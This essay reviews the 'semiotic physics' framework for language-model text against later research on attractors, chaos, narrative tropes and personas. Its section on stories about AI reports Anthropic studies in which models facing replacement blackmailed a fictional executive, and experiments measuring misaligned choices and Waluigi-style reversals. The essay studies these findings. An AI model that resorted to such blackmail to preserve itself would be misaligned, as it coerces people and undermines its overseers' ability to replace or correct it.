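In a growing text, the full context never returns to an earlier state. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having a model paraphrase a text, then repeatedly paraphrase its own output, for 15 rounds. Each paraphrase replaced the previous text as the model's only input, so the system could return to an earlier state.

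The wording usually settled into a cycle of two versions instead of drifting further and further from the original. In one example, GPT-4o-mini alternated between saying that the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, "serves as a safeguard" and that it "acts as a protection". Wang and colleagues scored each series by how similar each version was to the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical. On English sentences, the scores included 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, but comparisons between all pairs of rounds showed that the versions did alternate.

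The cycle was hard to break. It persisted under random switching between four prompts and between four models, which suggests that different models favour similar wordings. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the cycle remained until the text turned into nonsense. Wang and colleagues also tried changing 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

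Part of this stability comes from the set-up. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one went on to the next round. Choosing less probable candidates weakened the cycle but preserved the meaning less well. The cycle has two steps because, if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B. When Wang and colleagues also supplied the previous version and required the next one to differ from both it and the current version, the cycle had three steps. For a given sentence, the models seem to return to a few wordings, using whichever of them the instructions allow.

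These cycles are good evidence for attractors in the ordinary sense. They don't quite establish attractor sequences as the post defines them, because that definition requires slightly different starting texts to end up in the same place. The edited texts come closest to testing this, but the score compares each version only with earlier versions from the same series.

### Small changes to the prompt

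Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for chaos directly. They used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and always chose the most likely token, which removes the randomness of sampling. To change the prompt by less than a token, they added a tiny random amount to the numbers that represent its words inside the model. They compared the resulting texts and the model's internal states.

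In about 90% of cases, the two runs produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then at some point the small difference changed which token was most likely, so the two texts differed by a token. Each run continued from its own text after that, and the runs quickly separated.

Jaca and colleagues consider this a hallmark of chaos. It shows sensitivity to small changes, but doesn't look like the steady exponential growth in the definition of the Lyapunov exponent. They report that exponential curves generally fitted the data poorly, and propose counting the tokens until the first difference instead. A few months later, Farid still listed the exponent of text generation as unmeasured.

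Another of their experiments shows how the change to the prompt persists until it can affect a token. They limited how many recent tokens the model could use at each step. With a window of one token, the runs never separated, because no information about the altered prompt could reach later steps. With very small windows, they separated almost at once. With intermediate windows, they did not separate, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window before it had changed any token, and both runs continued from identical text. The delayed separation returned only with large windows. A model's sensitivity to its prompt therefore depends partly on how much of the text it can still use.

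Jaca and colleagues note that there is no standard way to measure distance in such spaces, so they tried several. The same two runs separated by every measure, but gradually by some and in one sudden step by others, and sentence embeddings gave smoother curves than the model's internal states. The value of an exponent would therefore depend on which measure a researcher picked, and the post doesn't specify one. Jaca and colleagues also compared whole texts in only one small model, and their altered prompts don't correspond to any actual wording, so the results don't show how much a user would change the answer by rephrasing a question.

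None of this work seems to have grown out of semiotic physics. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Jaca and colleagues cite the 2023 post, and Farid doesn't discuss it. They take their concepts from general dynamical systems theory, and the two later papers cite the earlier work on paraphrasing. Several groups independently described generated text in terms of attractors and Lyapunov exponents, which suggests that the analogy is natural, but not that the post's particular definitions are useful.

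### Is every token a fork in the road?

In metasemi's picture, each token drawn sends the text down one of many branches. This is strictly true whenever more than one token has a positive probability, but some forks are much bigger than others. One way to compare them is by the average information each draw adds. A fair coin flip adds one bit, while a step in a loop with a 0.7% chance of leaving adds only about 0.06 bits, because the text nearly always stays in the loop.

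The amount of information in a token doesn't measure how much the token matters, though. Choosing between "glad" and "happy" might add a full bit without affecting the rest of the story, while an unlikely "not" could reverse the conclusion of an argument. The paraphrasing experiments suggest that many choices of wording have no lasting effect. Jaca and colleagues found that a single different token was usually followed by a rapid separation, but this is weak evidence about tokens in general, because a tiny change could alter the choice only where two candidates were almost tied. They also measured the distance between the texts, not whether the model reached a different answer.

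A direct test would replace one token at a time with the next most likely candidate, generate many continuations from both the original and the altered text, and compare how often each leads to a particular outcome, such as a correct answer. The test would require many continuations because runs from the same text can end differently. If replacing most tokens left those frequencies unchanged and replacing a few shifted them a lot, a useful map of the text would show only those few tokens as forks.

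## Proposed laws of meaning and what they explain about models

Kirchner and coauthors propose several principles as candidate laws of semiotic physics. The principles come from theatre studies and from pragmatics, which studies how context affects what people mean. They are meant to explain why a text tends to take one branch rather than another, which even a good map of its forks wouldn't explain.

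### Wine bottles and Chekhov's gun

Someone who says "I'm cold" may want somebody else to close the window. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners work out such unstated meanings by describing four maxims that speakers usually follow: give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what you believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner).

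If a prompt mentions two bottles of wine on a table, the maxim of quantity makes the continuation unlikely to mention a third, even though "there are two bottles on the table" would still be strictly true if there were three. If a trusted friend in the story says it is raining, the maxim of quality makes it unlikely that the sky will turn out to be clear.

Chekhov's gun is the playwriting rule that a gun shown in the first act must go off in a later one. Kirchner and coauthors relate it to the maxim of relation and infer that the wine bottles should matter to the plot at some point. Someone studying conflict between two characters could therefore add an object to the prompt that makes such a conflict likely.

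Dramatic tension and tragedy can make such plans fail. In the post's example, a prompt describes a group of brilliant and determined alignment researchers, in the hope that the model will write a working solution to the alignment problem. But stories that begin this way often end badly, so the model may write a solution with an overlooked flaw that leads to a misaligned superintelligence. This worried the seminar's members, who hoped to get real alignment research from simulations.

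These are sensible observations about fiction, and a model trained on human writing should reproduce them to some extent. They are weak as laws because none of them is quantified, so nothing determines which one prevails when they conflict. In a detective story, the trusted friend who reports rain may be the murderer, and the false report may be the clue. If a happy ending confirms one law and a disaster confirms another, no ending can count against the theory. A first test could generate a thousand continuations with wine bottles in the prompt and a thousand without, then count how often wine affects the plot. The count would probably be higher for a play than for a property listing's description of a dining room.

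The "crud factor" would complicate this experiment. The statistician Paul Meehl used the term for the tendency of everything to correlate slightly with everything else. Two bottles of wine make a dinner party more likely, but also a romantic date, a celebration or a history of alcoholism, so adding them changes many things at once. A physics of text would need a much smaller set of variables that captures most of what matters. Kirchner and coauthors hope such a set exists, but they don't identify any of the variables.

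They also warn readers not to rely on these laws where safety is at stake, since the laws are only rules of thumb. But they add in a footnote that relying on the laws may be unavoidable if developers build transformative AI with deep learning.

### Stories about AI in the training data

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models read a fictional company's emails and learned that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Many resorted to blackmail. Anthropic cautions that putting so many important facts side by side may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model used the affair because it was in the prompt.

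In a control version, the compromising information remained but the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals were gone, and no model blackmailed anyone. The information alone was therefore not enough to produce blackmail. But removing the threat also removed most of the drama, so we can't tell from this control whether the models were following a strategy or a plot. A more informative test would keep the threat and surround the affair with dozens of facts that are equally scandalous but useless as leverage.

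In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain the blackmail partly as the continuation of a story. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which gave it little guidance for acting through software tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and continued it much as science fiction would.

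Two of their results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on made-up stories about admirable AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have.

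It is unclear how much of this improvement depended on narrative. Many of the stories also described the characters' reasons and emotions, and Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features mattered. In another experiment, chats in which the assistant advised a user about an ethical dilemma brought misbehaviour close to zero without telling a story.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of training text more directly. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, whose training data differed only in its content about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the data was added synthetic documents in which AIs behaved either badly or well. Each model then played an AI assistant and chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios.

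| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of good examples remained after assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included examples of well-behaved AIs. The bad examples had a smaller effect that did not last. After assistant training, the model whose data included them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

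These experiments are good evidence that models imitate the AIs they have read about, but they provide much less evidence about tropes. The synthetic documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction and film plots, so the effect of fiction alone is unknown. A choice between two actions also can't show whether disaster becomes more likely as a story goes on, as the law of tragedy would suggest.

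### Details that nothing decided

A human novelist may know from the first page who the murderer is, but when a model writes a detective novel, there may be no murderer until the text names one. Kirchner and coauthors call this gratuitous specification. A character's intentions, or even events in the character's past, may become definite only when the text mentions them, whereas in real life they would already be settled. The post compares the process to lazy rendering, in which a computer game draws a room only when the player is about to see it.

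So the best answer to "why the butler?" may be that it was possible. Kirchner and coauthors go further and say that things in these simulations are liable to happen without cause, so long as nothing has ruled them out. This is too strong, because the model and the earlier text determined that the butler had, say, a 60% chance and the gardener 5%, even if perhaps nothing determined that the draw would pick the butler. One can investigate what caused those probabilities.

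One can also measure how far the text has settled a detail by generating many continuations from the same point. If the butler is guilty in 98 of 100 final chapters, the murderer was practically fixed before the text named anyone. Greedy sampling involves no randomness, so the prompt and the model determine the murderer, even if nothing in the plot points to the butler.

The mathematician who objected to calling a token a state was concerned with details of a situation that the text leaves out. Someone telling a story about a princess may picture her in a blue dress without mentioning its colour. The text is then only a partial description of the imagined situation, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the situation itself.

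For a language model, the commenter preferred a slightly different picture, in which the model keeps many possible situations open and discards some as the text grows. If a reader asks what colour the dress is, the answer "blue" rules out red dresses but leaves many shades of blue. This fits well with gratuitous specification, because the dress needs no colour until someone asks.

But suppose the story has described the dress as blue, and the user then calls it red. No remaining situation contains a red dress, yet the model can continue the story. It might correct the user, give the princess a second dress or change the colour. The commenter concluded that GPT can act as a simulator but is not one.

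A defender of the theory could answer that the model is simulating a conversation between a storyteller and a forgetful listener, and simulating the princess only indirectly. The commenter had already raised a problem with this kind of reply by asking whether a model that predicts a book must simulate the author's whole world if the second half is darker because the author was fired. Unless the theory specifies beforehand which process the model is simulating, its defenders can always find one that fits the text.

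### The post's answers to its own questions

Kirchner and coauthors acknowledge that semiotic physics can't yet answer their three opening questions in detail. They do sketch what a mature version might say:

1. A model produces one text rather than another because of the shape of its "attractor landscape".
2. Parts of the prompt may pull the text towards an attractor through mechanisms such as Grice's maxims or Chekhov's gun.
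3. To get the outcomes they want, developers might avoid damaging the model's simulator properties during training, and eventually adjust its probabilities to strengthen or weaken particular tendencies.

A footnote admits that a term like "attractor landscape" contributes nothing to a solution by itself and "just begs the question" without a solid mathematical theory and effective algorithms. That is a fair criticism of the first answer. Saying that GPT wrote about a lawyer and a chatbot because the text lay near an attractor adds little to saying that such a story was likely.

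The third answer has held up best. Tice and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues each changed a model's tendencies by changing the text it was given, and neither group needed an attractor landscape.

### The Waluigi effect

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), Cleo Nardo tried to derive a prediction from attractors. The effect, named after Luigi's scheming counterpart in Nintendo's games, is that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the opposite property. In Nardo's example, a character called Bob declares in a prompt that croissants are terrible. Bob may be sincere, or he may be a secret croissant lover hiding from the breakfast police in a dystopian novel.

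Nardo gives three reasons to expect the second Bob. Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. Once a prompt has described a character in detail, reversing the description takes little extra information. And stories often pair a hero with an opposite.

Nardo then conjectures that these opposites, or waluigis, are attractors. A single word of praise for a croissant rules out a sincere Bob for good, but no number of denials rules out the waluigi, because a secret croissant lover can keep denying it. Nardo infers that a long enough conversation will collapse into a waluigi. As evidence, Nardo cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile in some published conversations and did not become friendly again. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* separates this "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture" from the effect itself, which could be real even if the conjecture is false.

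A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* doubted the argument, thinking it would fail for ideal probabilistic prediction. A small calculation shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Bob secretly loves croissants and that, if he does, he has a 5% chance of confessing in each reply. Each denial is then weak evidence that Bob is sincere. After 20 denials, the chance that he secretly loves croissants falls to 3.8%, and after 100 it is below 0.1%. However long the conversation lasts, the chance that he ever confesses is at most 10%.

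Collapse does become certain if the model sees only a limited number of past replies. If it sees the original prompt and the last 20 replies, for example, the chance of a confession never falls below about 0.2% per reply, so Bob will eventually confess. But if he then goes 20 replies without confessing again, the model no longer sees any confession, and the chance of another returns to what it was before. The waluigi would appear only from time to time, so Nardo's argument for a permanent collapse would still fail.

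Tice and colleagues found that training models on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices rarer, which also counts against a simple version of the effect. But they did not measure how easily a determined user could bring out the opposite behaviour, which is what Nardo's definition is about.

### When Claude talks to itself

Anthropic unexpectedly found a striking attractor in its assistant model Claude Opus 4. The model's system card (May 2025), a report on its abilities and behaviour, describes conversations between two copies of the model, which were given only minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emojis and blank space as "silence".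 Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times in each, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training. The text also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. One test started with plans for a criminal network on the darknet and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

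This is close to the ordinary meaning of an attractor, but the state depends on the experimental setup as well as the model. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually with warm thanks and before any apparent bliss. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* describes three explanations as plausible, and calling the pattern an attractor doesn't help us choose between them.

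The pattern also did not carry over to later models. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 conversations with each of several models. Spiritual bliss appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of the conversations with models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emojis 57% of the time, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish.

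Models' conversations seem to tend toward certain endings, but predicting Opus 4.6's endings from Opus 4's would have given the wrong answer. A theory that explained these endings should be able to predict how the next model's conversations will end before anyone runs them, or which change in training would make them end differently.

### One character among many

The seminar's members feared that assistant training might destroy a model's simulator properties. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that much of the simulator survives. On their account, a model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and assistant training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users are talking to something like a character in a story that the model generates.

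This would explain why Claude behaves worse under another name, since the name moves it away from the character that Anthropic trained. It also fits another finding by Kutasov and colleagues, that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers depending on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

The persona account gives more practical guidance than an attractor landscape. Marks and colleagues recommended adding positive AI characters to training data, and three months later Kutasov and colleagues reported that this worked. Both groups work at Anthropic and share members, so this was not an independent test. The account gives no obvious reason why one version of the Assistant would end in Sanskrit and another in emojis. *The Persona Selection Model* leaves open whether models will remain this persona-like as developers do more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model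 for its results rather than for predicting text.

### Studying the text or the model

Erik, the commenter who found the counterexample to Proposition 1, also suggested examining the model's internals instead of the text it produces.

The post gives a good argument for this view. The words "Donald Trump" carry almost no information about the man, so Kirchner and coauthors conclude that the model must contain an "interpreter" that turns signs into meanings. If so, a law based only on the text leaves out most of what produces the next sentence.

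Erik still thought that Lyapunov exponents might become useful tools. He also thought that long chains of written reasoning could make trajectories more important, and such chains have since become common. Farid's small reasoning model went round in circles on some maths problems, a failure that develops over hundreds of tokens. The spiritual bliss conversations also support metasemi's case for studying outputs, because it is hard to see how anyone would have discovered them by examining a single step.

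Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can also provide clues. When Anthropic used "activation verbalizers", which put a model's internal activity into words, the philosopher Thomas Nagel came up during discussions of consciousness. That hints at what the model was drawing on, but doesn't explain why it wrote one sentence rather than another. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team turned to a more pragmatic kind of interpretability, based on tasks that test whether a method helps with safety problems in today's models. Erik was probably right about where the explanation lies, but nobody has yet extracted a complete one.

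Academic researchers have made little use of semiotic physics. *Informal Safety Guarantees* builds on Kirchner's idea, and Bereska and Gavves (2023) cite the seminar's opening post. The word "attractor" has become much more popular than the theory. Anthropic, for example, uses it in its system cards without any of the post's definitions.
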